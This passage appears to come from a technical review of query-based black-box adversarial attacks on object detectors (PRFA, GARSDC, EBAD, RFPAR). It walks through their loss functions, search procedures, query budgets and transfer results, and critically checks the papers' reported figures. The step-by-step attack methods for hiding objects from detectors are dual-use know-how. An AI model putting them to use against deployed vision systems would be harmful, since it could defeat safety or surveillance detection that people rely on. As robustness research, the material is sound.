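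Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to trust with 100 images. At COCO's average of seven objects per image, that is about 700 objects in 80 classes, or fewer than nine per class on average, and mAP weights every class equally, however few examples it has. The noise is visible in two results where an attack raised mAP. SignHunter raised YOLOv3's mAP on small objects from 0.16 to 0.19, and NES raised FCOS's on large objects from 0.74 to 0.77. The images may also be easier than usual, since Faster R-CNN's clean score of 0.51 is close to the 0.539 that the much newer YOLOv8x gets on the full validation set.

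### Missing objects or loose boxes

Liang and colleagues report no removal rate, so the number of objects that PRFA hid is unknown, but the mAP at single IoU limits gives some indirect evidence. On Faster R-CNN, PRFA cuts mAP by 67 per cent at the strict limit of 0.75, from 0.57 to 0.19, and by 42 per cent at the looser limit of 0.50, from 0.72 to 0.42. On YOLOv3, the falls are 53 and 34 per cent. Some of the damage on these two detectors therefore seems to come from boxes that still overlap their objects but fit them badly, which the IoU term rewards. On ATSS and FCOS the two falls are nearly equal, so badly fitting boxes probably explain less of the damage there.

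PRFA lowered mAP most for large objects. On YOLOv3, mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.36 for objects covering more than 96 by 96 pixels, but only from 0.16 to 0.13 for those under 32 by 32 pixels.

### An average close to the query cap

PRFA's average of 2,949 queries on YOLOv3 includes runs that reached the 4,000-query cap, so it isn't the average number needed to clear a scene. At least 26 per cent of runs must have stopped early, which is the share if those runs used no queries: (4,000 − 2,949) / 4,000. If they used 2,000 queries each, the share would be 53 per cent. On DetectoRS, where PRFA averaged 3,925 queries, the minimum is 2 per cent.

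The average query count can't put an upper limit on the share of runs that succeeded, but mAP helps. An image on which the attack fully succeeds contributes no true positives at an IoU threshold of 0.50, yet the attack only lowered YOLOv3's mAP at that threshold from 0.70 to 0.46. Some of the remaining mAP may come from low-scoring boxes that a user would never see. Even so, many runs must have used up their 4,000 queries with correct detections still in the image. When most runs end this way, mAP at the query cap measures an attack better than its average query count does.

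### What each component adds

Liang and colleagues switched the parts of PRFA on and off against Faster R-CNN:

| Version | mAP | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain squares, whole image | 0.28 | 3,787 |
| + restricted search area | 0.26 | 3,667 |
| + restricted area and flip | 0.24 | 3,342 |
| + restricted area and several squares | 0.22 | 3,513 |
| All three (PRFA) | 0.21 | 3,331 |

The restricted area lowers mAP by 0.02 and saves 120 queries. The effects of the other two parts, the flip and the use of several squares, depend on which is added first. The flip lowers mAP by 0.02 and saves 325 queries if it is added before the extra squares, but lowers mAP by 0.01 and saves 182 queries if it is added after them. The extra squares lower mAP by 0.04 and save 154 queries if they are added before the flip, but lower mAP by 0.03 and save 11 queries if they are added after it. In either order,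 the extra squares lower mAP more than the flip does, but save fewer queries.

Liang and colleagues credit the flip with 29 per cent of the reduction in mAP and 97 per cent of the reduction in queries. The 29 per cent is a share of the whole improvement over plain squares, but the 97 per cent excludes the queries already saved by restricting the area. Measured against plain squares, the flip accounts for about 71 per cent of the query saving.

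The extra squares help a lot, which is odd because the schedule drops them after 100 queries. Perhaps a good rough pattern matters early on because everything later builds on it. The table doesn't show whether this is right, and it covers only the detector on which PRFA's lead over Square Attack is largest. A similar test on FCOS would have been more informative, because at least one of the three changes may have done harm there.

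### Images made against one detector, shown to another

Liang and colleagues also ran the other detectors on the finished images from each attack. The table gives the resulting mAP, with direct attacks in bold.

| Images made against | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | ATSS | FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | **0.24** | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.22 | **0.21** | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| ATSS | 0.24 | 0.26 | **0.20** | 0.28 |
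| FCOS | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.35 | **0.23** |

The direct attack does the most damage to three of the four detectors, but not to YOLOv3. It lowers YOLOv3's score to 0.24, while images made against Faster R-CNN lower it to 0.22 and images made against FCOS lower it to 0.16. Changes that hurt YOLOv3 more were therefore possible within the same L-infinity limit, but the direct attack didn't find them in up to 4,000 queries.

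The exact figure of 0.16 may be unreliable. YOLOv3's mAP is lower on the FCOS images than under the direct attack by 0.06 for small objects, 0.01 for medium ones and 0.04 for large ones, but by 0.08 overall. It is unusual for the overall difference to be larger than all three, though it is possible because the overall figure is not their average. ATSS's score for small objects on the same FCOS images also looks wrong, because it is 0.36, higher than the 0.32 on the clean images.

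PRFA's images also transfer better than those from three attacks that use gradients. In Liang and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN, Dispersion Reduction, DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM cut mAP to between 0.01 and 0.05, while PRFA cut it only to 0.21. On YOLOv3, however, the images from the gradient attacks left mAP at 0.40 to 0.43, barely below the clean 0.45, while PRFA's images lowered it to 0.22. One possible reason is that PRFA's coarse pattern of rectangles is not fitted as closely to one network's weights as a gradient attack's changes are.

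An attacker could use transfer to attack YOLOv3 without querying it. Making the FCOS images took 3,395 queries on average, but all of them went to FCOS, which the attacker could run on their own computer.

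## GARSDC and EBAD: attacks that start from the attacker's own models

An attacker who can run other detectors can use them as surrogates for the victim model instead of starting from a random pattern. GARSDC and EBAD both combine gradients from surrogates with queries to the victim. GARSDC, which Liang and colleagues presented at the ECCV conference in 2022 as a follow-up to PRFA, uses surrogates to prepare a starting point and then makes up to 4,000 queries. EBAD, from the CVPR conference in 2023, computes every change on surrogates and needs only about ten queries.

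### How false detections lower mAP

PRFA's loss looks only at detections with the right label. GARSDC's also gives credit for false ones. For each detection, take the margin between the score of its label and the highest score of any other class. The attacker minimises

F = 0.5 × (sum of the margins of true positives) − 0.5 × (sum of the margins of false positives),

with true positives judged at an IoU limit of 0.50. (As with PRFA's published loss, an attacker who sees only one score per box can't compute this exactly.) Suppose the detector finds a dog with a margin of 0.80 and wrongly reports a cat on a dustbin with a margin of 0.30. F is then 0.25. If a change leaves the dog alone but raises the cat's margin to 0.50, F falls to 0.15, and the attacker has made progress without hiding anything.

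The same thing can happen to mAP. Suppose a detector finds two dogs, with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and reports no false "dog" boxes, so AP is 1.00. An attack then adds three false "dog" boxes with scores above 0.90. When the boxes are ranked by score, precision is 1/4 at the first real dog and 2/5 at the second, so AP drops to 0.40. The detector still reports both dogs with their old scores, and the removal rate is zero. If the false boxes had scored below 0.80, AP would have stayed at 1.00. Evaluators rank all the boxes of a class together, so a confident false dog in one image also lowers precision on dogs in other images.

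Another reason Liang and colleagues want false boxes is that these can block the replacement boxes described earlier. This can happen through NMS. Suppose a dog's true box is 100 pixels wide, and the detector gives a high score to a box of the same size 40 pixels too far to the right. Its IoU with the dog is 60/140 = 0.43, so it counts as a false positive. A better box, only 10 pixels too far to the right, has an IoU of 0.82 with the dog and 0.54 with the loose box. With an NMS limit of 0.5, the loose box eliminates the better one if it scores higher. The evaluation then records a missed dog, although a user would see a "dog" box covering 60 per cent of the animal.

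### From two surrogates to a genetic search

A genetic algorithm keeps several candidate solutions, copies features from the better ones into the worse ones (crossover) and adds random changes (mutation). It needs no gradient, but it copes badly with very large problems, and the attacker here has more than two million colour values to set. GARSDC therefore gives the algorithm a good start and lets it work on small regions:

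1. **Prepare two sets of changes.** Run 20 gradient steps on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 network, and 20 on SSD, an older one-stage detector with a VGG-16 network. Each run pushes the surrogate's predicted labels away from the right answers.
2. **Pick a region.** Choose a random patch covering 5 per cent of the image. The patch size halves after 20, 100, 400, 1,000 and 2,000 queries.
3. **Check it.** Drop the patch if it overlaps none of the predicted boxes.
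4. **Split it into four parts.** In each part, compare the two candidates, giving more weight to detections that overlap the patch. The worse candidate takes over values from the better one and mutates.
5. **Keep the best result** and repeat until the attack reaches its goal or uses up its queries.

Liang and colleagues based their choice of surrogates on a review of more than 40 detectors. Over 80 per cent used an image network from the ResNet family, and changes made on a ResNet-based detector worked against most of the others. They added SSD, which uses VGG-16, because VGG-16 lacks ResNet's skip connections, so changes made on it should look different and give the algorithm more to combine. They stopped at about 20 gradient steps because longer runs fitted the surrogate too closely and transferred less well.

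### Results on six detectors

The test conditions match PRFA's, including the L-infinity limit of 0.05. The last two columns compare GARSDC with PRFA.

| Detector (network) | Clean mAP | mAP after GARSDC | Average queries | mAP below PRFA by | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS (ResNet-101) | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1,837 | 0.16 | 1,663 |
| GFL (ResNeXt-101) | 0.59 | 0.16 | 1,838 | 0.15 | 1,732 |
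| CenterNet (ResNet-18) | 0.44 | 0.12 | 2,817 | 0.13 | 880 |
| FCOS (ResNeXt-101) | 0.54 | 0.15 | 3,106 | 0.08 | 289 |
| YOLOX (yolo-s) | 0.52 | 0.23 | 2,691 | 0.08 | 529 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.28 | 2,938 | 0.13 | 987 |

GARSDC beats PRFA on every detector, by 0.12 on average. This lead is much larger than PRFA's 0.02 lead over Square Attack, and it is hard to attribute to a small test set.

GARSDC reduces queries by about 1,000 per image, not "by about 1000 times", as the abstract states. The text of the paper gives an average of 980 fewer queries, and the published figures for the six detectors work out at 1,013 fewer, a drop of 29 per cent from 3,551 to 2,538.

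Liang and colleagues say that the improvement is mainly on small and medium-sized objects, which is true of the relative reduction in mAP but not the absolute one. Averaged over the six detectors, GARSDC lowers the mAP left by PRFA by a further 0.09 on small objects (58 per cent), 0.13 on medium ones (43 per cent) and 0.15 on large ones (33 per cent). They also call DetectoRS the hardest detector to attack and suggest that its unusual filters protect it, but it started from the highest mAP and lost 54 per cent of it, close to YOLOX's 56 per cent.

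There is no removal rate for any of these detectors. Some of the mAP lost under PRFA could come from loose boxes, and under GARSDC some could also come from false detections, which Liang and colleagues note are numerous. YOLOX's fall in mAP from 0.52 to 0.23 is therefore weak evidence about how many objects disappeared.

### Where the improvement comes from

GARSDC differs from PRFA in its objective, its search and its starting point. Liang and colleagues tested several combinations on two detectors. Each cell gives mAP and the average number of queries.

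| Version | GFL | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|
| PRFA | 0.31 / 3,570 | 0.31 / 3,220 |
| PRFA with the new objective | 0.27 / 3,604 | 0.28 / 3,109 |
| PRFA started from Faster R-CNN | 0.21 / 3,359 | 0.31 / 3,175 |
| Genetic search of the whole image, same start | 0.25 / 3,401 | 0.42 / 3,600 |
| + random regions | 0.20 / 3,133 | 0.29 / 3,201 |
| + splitting into parts | 0.18 / 3,037 | 0.31 / 3,170 |
| + second start from SSD (GARSDC) | 0.16 / 1,838 | 0.23 / 2,691 |

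The new objective lowers PRFA's result by 0.04 on GFL and 0.03 on YOLOX and barely changes the number of queries. Starting from Faster R-CNN lowers the result by 0.10 on GFL, whose ResNeXt network is closely related to ResNet, but does not lower it on YOLOX, which has its own network design.

The genetic search seems less important than the name GARSDC ("Genetic Algorithm with Random Subset selection and Divide-and-Conquer") suggests. With the same start from Faster R-CNN, PRFA reaches 0.21 on GFL and the genetic version reaches 0.18, while both reach 0.31 on YOLOX. The genetic version presumably also benefits from the new objective, so the search itself may contribute nothing. Splitting the regions into parts helps by 0.02 on GFL and hurts by 0.02 on YOLOX.

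Adding SSD reduces the query count the most, by 1,199 on GFL and 479 on YOLOX, which is 69 and 91 per cent of GARSDC's total reduction relative to PRFA. On YOLOX it also accounts for the entire 0.08 improvement in mAP. Liang and colleagues credit the variety that a second surrogate brings, but changes computed on SSD may simply transfer better to these two detectors. A run that started from SSD alone would have helped to decide between these explanations, and a run of PRFA with access to both starts would have shown whether the genetic algorithm is needed.

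### EBAD: queries that adjust weights

In GARSDC, the victim's output decides which pixel changes survive. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023), in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, use it only to decide how much each surrogate should influence the next attempt. Their attacker takes N surrogates and computes changes that minimise

α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + … + α_N L_N,

where L_i is the training loss of surrogate i for the output the attacker wants, and α_i is its weight. The attacker submits the result to the victim. If it fails, the attacker raises or lowers one weight by a fixed step, computes new changes on the surrogates, queries again, keeps whichever weight gave the lowest loss on the victim, and moves on to the next weight. With five surrogates the attacker is searching over five numbers instead of two million, which is why so few queries are enough.

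The starting weights matter a great deal, because detectors calculate their losses in different ways. In attacks that try to change an object's label, YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the gradient steps would serve YOLOv3 and almost ignore the other model. EBAD sets

α_i = (L₁ + … + L_N) / (N × L_i).

For losses of 60 and 1, the weights are 61/120 = 0.51 and 61/2 = 30.5, and both weighted losses come to 30.5.

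In the main experiment, the attacker tries to make the victim relabel one object as a chosen class that isn't in the picture, rather than miss it. An IoU above 0.3 counts as a match. Cai and colleagues used 500 PASCAL VOC images, an L-infinity limit of 10/255, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates, and at most five queries. With equal, fixed weights, the average success rate on five victims was 10 per cent. Balancing the starting weights raised it to 28 per cent, and adding queries raised it to 49 per cent, ranging from 29 per cent on DETR to 57 per cent on FreeAnchor. Most of the gain from querying came in the first two steps. On COCO images, the average was lower, at 31 per cent. Using five surrogates instead of one raised the success rate against DETR on the VOC images from 11 to 53 per cent.

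Cai and colleagues test suppression only in a short supplementary experiment. Using five surrogates against ATSS, they report an mAP of 0.00 after 10 queries, compared with 0.04 after 1,837 for GARSDC. Taken at face value, this is by far the fewest queries any attack so far has needed to remove detections. But the test covers only one detector, the supplement gives neither the number of images nor the L-infinity limit, and one of the surrogates was FCOS, a close relative of ATSS.

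### EBAD on other detectors

Nguyen and colleagues tested EBAD much more widely in their survey and got far weaker results. In one experiment, they used each of seven detectors as the only surrogate against all seven, including itself, giving 49 pairs. They measured the percentage fall in mAP on 500 COCO images, with an L-infinity limit of 10/255 on the perturbation.

| Victim | Surrogate is the victim itself | Average over the six other surrogates |
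|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet-V2) | 43.4 | 4.4 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-50) | 27.4 | 11.1 |
| YOLOv3 (DarkNet-53) | 22.8 | 5.1 |
| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 18.3 | 6.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| GLIP (Swin-T) | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 8.0 | 7.9 |

When the surrogate is the victim model, the attack is effectively white-box. The small YOLOv3 with a MobileNet-V2 network is the easiest detector to attack in that setting, but the hardest when the attacker has to use another model. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that white-box and black-box robustness are not correlated. The correlation across the seven detectors is −0.23, though seven is too few to rule out a modest correlation, positive or negative. These results suggest that testing a detector only with its own gradients tells a developer little about how well it would resist an attacker who uses surrogates.

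The white-box column measures resistance only to EBAD. DETR looks the most resistant, but images made on RetinaNet hurt it slightly more (8.8 per cent) than images made with its own gradients, which suggests that the attack was weak more than that DETR is robust. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) used the gradients of DETR with ResNet-50 to cut its mAP from 0.421 to 0.041, a fall of 90 per cent, under a tighter perturbation limit of 0.031.

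The advice to choose a surrogate with the victim's type of image network held for only some of the pairs. RetinaNet was vulnerable to attacks from surrogates that shared its ResNet-50, especially Faster R-CNN, at 19.1 per cent. For FCOS and DETR, sharing ResNet-50 made almost no difference.

Nguyen and colleagues also made images with RetinaNet as the queried victim and showed them to 26 other detectors. DETR's mAP (at an IoU threshold of 0.50) fell by 16.6 per cent with two surrogates and 25.5 per cent with four. The mAP of Grounding DINO with a Swin-B network, a newer detector that also learned from text, fell by only 4.1 and 6.1 per cent. Random noise of the same size lowered the two detectors' mAP by 5.5 and 2.5 per cent, so part of each fall is not due to the attack's design. The falls were largest for small objects, the opposite of PRFA's effect on YOLOv3. With four surrogates, Grounding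 DINO's mAP fell by 14.2 per cent on small objects and 3.5 per cent on large ones.

These falls are hard to reconcile with an mAP of 0.00 on ATSS. In the survey, EBAD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 22.6 per cent, even with the victim among the surrogates, and ten queries did no better than one. The most likely explanation is the attack's goal. The survey lists EBAD as a relabelling attack, and if Nguyen and colleagues ran it that way, its goal was to change the label of one object per image and leave the rest alone. In an image with seven objects, a completely successful attack would leave six correct detections.

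### What the attacker needs

Both attacks need working detectors whose gradients the attacker can compute, and a graphics card to run them. These requirements are modest, since many detectors are free to download and EBAD took about one second per query with five surrogates on a single RTX 3090. Cai and colleagues consider the need for varied surrogates to be EBAD's main limitation.

Both attacks also need surrogates that resemble the victim. In Cai and colleagues' tests and in the survey, the surrogates and victims all came from the MMDetection toolbox and were trained on the same COCO photographs with the same 80 classes. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* that access to the victim's training data and knowledge of its number of classes break the black-box assumption, and find that they make transfer look more effective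 than it is. GARSDC and EBAD would probably both do worse against a company's detector trained on private images with its own list of classes. GARSDC could still rely on its queries, but EBAD can compensate for a bad set of surrogates only by changing their weights.

A surrogate from the target's family can be very effective, though. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) attacks the attention weights inside DETR-type detectors, which control how much each location in the image draws on every other location. The attack makes small pixel changes that flatten or scramble these weights wherever the detector has found an object. When it uses DETR's own gradients and a limit of 0.031, the mAP of DETR with ResNet-50 falls from 0.421 to 0.010, while random changes leave it at 0.399. Images made this way on DETR also lower the mAP of DINO, another DETR-type detector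 with ResNet-50, from 0.492 to 0.122 without a single query. *Corrupting Attention* summarizes *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) as finding that attacks transfer easily between DETR variants but much less well to detectors such as Faster R-CNN. DDQ DETR is also a DETR variant, so a DETR surrogate would be an obvious choice against it, but these papers don't test that.

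### Is GARSDC a surrogate attack?

Jayasundara and colleagues compare their attack with eleven others and sort them into "surrogate" attacks, which develop the image changes on a substitute model and then transfer them to the victim, and "victim" attacks, which develop them on the victim itself. They list GARSDC as a surrogate attack with more than 3,000 iterations and an mAP of 0.060 on DETR with ResNet-50, and EBAD as a victim attack with 10 iterations and an mAP of 0.349.

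By that definition the label doesn't fit GARSDC. Its surrogates supply 20 gradient steps each, and the thousands of iterations are queries to the victim. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack in the usual way, as one in which the attacker doesn't query the victim while preparing the image. A reader who took the label literally would think that GARSDC had brought DETR down to 0.060 without querying it. The label still has some justification, since the ablation suggests that much of GARSDC's advantage over PRFA comes from its surrogates.

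The mislabelling seems to come from Yahn and colleagues, whose comparison figures Jayasundara and colleagues reused. Yahn and colleagues' table calls GARSDC a surrogate attack, but their text puts it among the victim-based ones. They classify EBAD as victim-based because adjusting the weights requires the victim's loss. This is ordinary query feedback if the attacker can work out a usable loss from the reported boxes and scores, but if EBAD needs the victim's full training loss, it needs more than a normal detection service returns. In either case, EBAD never uses the victim's gradients and computes all its pixel changes on surrogates, so it is closer to a surrogate attack than GARSDC is. *RobustBlack* (2024), which covers attacks on classifiers, avoids the problem by treating methods that combine surrogates with query feedback as a separate group, and both GARSDC and EBAD belong in that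 group.

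## RFPAR: changing a few pixels to hide objects from YOLOv8 and DDQ

RFPAR (Remember and Forget Pixel Attack using Reinforcement Learning) changes a few hundred pixels as much as possible and leaves the rest of the image alone. PRFA, GARSDC and EBAD can change large parts of an image, but they change each colour value only slightly. Song and colleagues presented RFPAR at NeurIPS in 2024 and describe it as the first query-based pixel attack on object detectors. It is score-based and needs no surrogate model.

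### Pixel attacks on classifiers

The first pixel attacks targeted image classifiers. OnePixel (2019) keeps a population of candidate changes, each a set of pixel positions and colours, and combines them to make new candidates. ScratchThat draws curves across the image instead of changing single pixels. Pixle copies the brightness of pixels in one patch of the image to other places.

Song and colleagues ran all three attacks and RFPAR on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Each cell gives the share of images whose label the attack changed, then the average number of queries.

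| Classifier | OnePixel | Pixle | RFPAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 9.3% / 1,453 | 51.4% / 728 | 64.1% / 613 |
| ResNeXt50 | 8.1% / 5,100 | 89.1% / 663 | 95.3% / 442 |
| RegNetX-32GF | 12.3% / 1,358 | 73.7% / 705 | 88.4% / 484 |
| DenseNet161 | 14.1% / 1,248 | 82.3% / 625 | 91.7% / 464 |
| MNASNet | 14.2% / 1,128 | 83.7% / 607 | 95.0% / 442 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 8.1% / 1,461 | 69.6% / 769 | 86.6% / 596 |

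RFPAR had a higher success rate than Pixle on every classifier, by 12 percentage points on average, and changed fewer colour values (138 to 213, against Pixle's 240 to 538). OnePixel's low success rates are less informative because it changed only 15 colour values per image (three for each of five pixels).

Song and colleagues attribute RFPAR's lead over Pixle partly to its use of scattered pixels, which they say work better than patches. But Square Attack needed far fewer queries with uniform squares than with scattered pixels. Its L-infinity limit capped how much each pixel could change, though, and the best shape may well be different when each pixel can change completely.

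### How the search works

RFPAR chooses its pixels with a small neural network that it trains from scratch during the attack. On a detector, one run goes like this:

1. Feed the current image to the network. For each pixel it will change, the network outputs the mean and spread of normal distributions over positions and colours.
2. Draw positions and colours from these distributions. Each red, green and blue value becomes either zero or the maximum, so a changed pixel has one of eight colours, such as black, white or pure red.
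3. Query the victim model with the changed image and compute a reward.
4. If the reward is the highest so far, store it together with the image.
5. Train the network so that choices with high rewards become more likely, and go back to step 1 with the same starting image.
6. After 20 tries in a row without real progress, reset the network and the memory, and start again from the stored image.

In the attack's name, "remember" refers to steps 1 to 5 and "forget" refers to step 6. Each pass through all six steps adds a new batch of changed pixels to the image. The attack ends when it succeeds or after 100 passes.

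The size of a batch depends on the pixel rate α. For an image of height H and width W, it is

N = α × (H + W) / 2.

COCO photographs are typically about 640 by 480 pixels. At that size, RFPAR changes 28 pixels per cycle at the highest rate tested (α = 0.05) and five or six at the lowest (α = 0.01).

"Real progress" means a reward at least 5 per cent higher than the stored one. If the best reward so far is 1.20, a reward of 1.23 replaces it in memory, but only a reward of 1.26 or more also restarts the count of 20.

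### Calculating one reward

The reward is the total fall in confidence scores plus the number of objects removed:

r = Σ [f_o(x) − f_o(x′)] + n(x) − n(x′),

where f_o is the score of object o, and n counts the objects with scores above 0.5. Suppose a detector reports three objects, and one batch of pixels changes their scores as follows:

| Object | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
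| Person | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Bicycle | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The scores fall by 0.23 in total. The bicycle's score has dropped below 0.5, which adds 1, so the reward is 1.23. If the detector doesn't return scores below 0.5 and the attacker treats the bicycle's new score as zero, that score falls by 0.55 and the reward is 1.68.

The sum of the score differences equals the difference between the two lists' total scores, so the attacker can add up the scores in each list without matching new boxes to old objects, the problem described earlier. Using totals also means that a dog relabelled "sheep" with a high score adds almost nothing to the attacker's reward, and that a new false detection lowers the reward by more than 1.

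The reward depends mostly on whether an object's score falls below the threshold. Lowering the dog's score from 0.90 to 0.52 would add only 0.38 to the reward, while the bicycle's much smaller drop added at least 1.10 because it crossed the threshold. The search should therefore tend to hide objects detected with low confidence first and those detected with the highest confidence last.

The threshold of 0.5 also makes removal easier than YOLOv8's default of 0.25, at which the bicycle would still count as detected.

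### Why the network forgets

Song and colleagues first tried a more usual form of reinforcement learning, in which the network adds one pixel at a time and learns from the whole sequence. Training fluctuated, which they attribute to the order of the pixels. If pixel A lowers a score by 0.1 and pixel B lowers it by another 0.3, the final image is the same in either order and its score is 0.4 lower. But the training objective adds up the total fall after each step and gives earlier steps less weight. With a factor of 0.9, A followed by B is worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.49, and B followed by A is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.67. The problem grows with the number of pixels, since even ten can be added in about 3.6 million orders. RFPAR avoids it by choosing a whole batch of pixels at once and rewarding the batch immediately.

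This relies on each batch making some progress by itself. If two batches lower the dog's score only in combination, the search has no basis for keeping the first.

An ablation on the six ImageNet classifiers tested the memory and the reset separately and together. Memory alone raised the success rate considerably, the reset alone made almost no difference, and the two together did best. Song and colleagues say that the versions ran under similar query conditions, which is only roughly true. Averaged over the classifiers, the attack used 552 queries with neither part, 755 with memory alone, 438 with the reset alone, and 507 with both. Some of the benefit of memory alone may therefore come from its extra queries. With both parts, the attack succeeded more often than with neither and used fewer queries, so the combination does seem to help.

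The ablation doesn't show whether the neural network helps, because Song and colleagues didn't compare it with choosing pixels at random. The network has only a few dozen tries to learn from before each reset.

Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage over random search in a test on a related task, segmentation. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers behind RFPAR, adapted RFPAR to segmentation, removed its access to scores, and compared it with Sparse-RS, which tries random pixels and keeps the ones that help. Each attack had 1,000 queries and could change about 5 per cent of the pixels. Across two models and three datasets, Sparse-RS did more damage in four cases, RFPAR did more in one, and they tied in one. However, Sparse-RS changed slightly more pixels, and RFPAR's network may learn more when it has access to scores.

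### Results on four detectors

The main detector experiment attacked YOLOv8n and the four-scale version of DDQ DETR on images from the COCO validation set. An appendix adds ATSS and Deformable DETR, a DETR variant in which each object query uses only a few points of the feature maps. The removal rate is the share of objects that disappeared from each image, averaged over all images.

| Detector | Clean mAP | α | Removal rate | mAP after attack | Colour values changed | Queries |
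|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.398 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.218 | 521 | 1,403 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.398 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.111 | 2,043 | 1,254 |
| DDQ DETR | 0.376 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.125 | 391 | 1,450 |
| DDQ DETR | 0.376 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.054 | 1,780 | 1,528 |
| ATSS | 0.227 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.048 | 491 | 1,530 |
| ATSS | 0.227 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.006 | 2,074 | 1,288 |
| Deformable DETR | 0.339 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.170 | 333 | 1,466 |
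| Deformable DETR | 0.339 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.073 | 1,274 | 1,335 |

Unlike the PRFA and GARSDC results, the RFPAR results include removal rates. They show that a black-box attacker can hide most of the objects in ordinary photographs with fewer than 2,000 queries on average, but they don't show how often the attack hid every object in a photograph.

Larger batches hide more objects without using many more queries. For YOLOv8n, the average query count stays between 1,254 and 1,427 across all five pixel rates, probably because each cycle achieves more, so the attack needs fewer cycles.

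The replacement boxes that NMS can let through don't seem to limit RFPAR much. At the highest pixel rate, YOLOv8n and ATSS, which both use NMS on their output, lost more objects than the two end-to-end detectors. The four models differ in many other ways, so this isn't evidence that NMS makes a detector easier to attack. For example, ATSS may give lower scores. If many of its boxes start just above 0.5, a small drop in score is enough to remove them.

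### Why removal rate and mAP disagree

At α = 0.05, which detector looks weaker depends on the metric. YOLOv8n loses more of its objects (91 per cent, against 83 per cent for DDQ DETR), but DDQ DETR loses more of its clean mAP (86 per cent, against 72 per cent for YOLOv8n).

Low-scoring boxes can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose a detector finds two dogs with scores of 0.90 and 0.80, and an attack lowers the scores to 0.30 and 0.20. Both dogs count as removed, but AP is still 1.00 if the evaluation includes low-scoring boxes and no false "dog" box ranks above these two. AP falls to zero if the evaluation drops boxes that score below 0.5.

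The clean results suggest that the evaluation may have treated the detectors differently. YOLOv8n's clean mAP of 0.398 is close to its published 0.373, but DDQ DETR's 0.376 is far below the 0.513 that Zhang and colleagues report, and ATSS's 0.227 is far below their 0.395. This would happen if the evaluation kept low-scoring boxes for YOLOv8n but dropped them for DDQ DETR and ATSS. It would also explain why YOLOv8n keeps 28 per cent of its mAP with only 9 per cent of its objects left, while for DDQ DETR the two shares are close, at 14 and 17 per cent. This is a guess from the numbers, and a different choice of images could explain part of the gap.

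mAP also weights every class equally, so an attack that hides nearly every person but few toasters has a high removal rate and a modest effect on mAP.

The ranking by removal rate isn't stable anyway:

| α | YOLOv8n | DDQ DETR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

At the three middle rates, DDQ DETR loses more objects than YOLOv8n, which agrees with the mAP results. The two measures disagree at α = 0.05 because YOLOv8n's removal rate jumps by 0.15, while its mAP falls only from 0.150 to 0.111. Song and colleagues give no error bars, citing the computation required, so it is hard to tell whether the jump is real. DDQ DETR loses the larger share of its mAP at every rate, but that comparison depends on the doubtful clean values.

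### How many pixels change

Song and colleagues state that the attack on COCO changes 0.02 per cent of the image. That doesn't fit the 2,043 changes they report for YOLOv8n at α = 0.05.

They define L0 as the number of non-zero elements in the change to the image, which has three values per pixel. OnePixel's constant 15 is consistent with counting values rather than pixels, and so is the reported total of 1,254 queries. If the 2,043 were pixels, the attack would need 73 cycles of 28 pixels. At 20 or more queries per cycle, that would take at least 1,460 queries.

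So 2,043 colour values are about 681 pixels, or 0.22 per cent of the 307,200 pixels in a 640 by 480 image. That is about eleven times the stated 0.02 per cent. If the 2,043 were pixels, the share would be 0.67 per cent. For 681 pixels to make up 0.02 per cent, the image would need 3.4 million pixels, far more than any COCO photograph has. Even the lowest pixel rate, with 521 changed values, works out at 0.06 per cent. A misplaced decimal point could explain most of the mismatch.

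Individual images can come close to the stated figure. In one example, the detector misses both objects after the attack changes 0.027 per cent of the pixels. At 640 by 480, that is 84 pixels, or three batches of 28.

Changing 0.22 per cent of the pixels means changing about one in 450. Each changed pixel is a dot of black, white or pure colour, and Song and colleagues accept that people can notice these dots in some cases. *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) criticises pixel attacks in general because limiting only the number of changed pixels allows obvious distortions.

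Song and colleagues compare the dots to hot and dead pixels in a faulty camera sensor, but the resemblance is only visual, because RFPAR picks the dots' positions and colours over more than a thousand queries, while a fault puts them in arbitrary places. A test with the same number of random dots would have shown how much a real sensor fault affects the detectors.

### Comparing queries on classifiers and detectors

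On average, RFPAR needed nearly three times as many queries on YOLOv8n and DDQ DETR as on the six classifiers, but the settings differed.

The ImageNet images were 224 by 224 pixels, about a sixth of the area of a typical COCO photograph. On classifiers, the attack changed two pixels per cycle and reset the network after three tries without progress, compared with up to 28 pixels and 20 tries on detectors.

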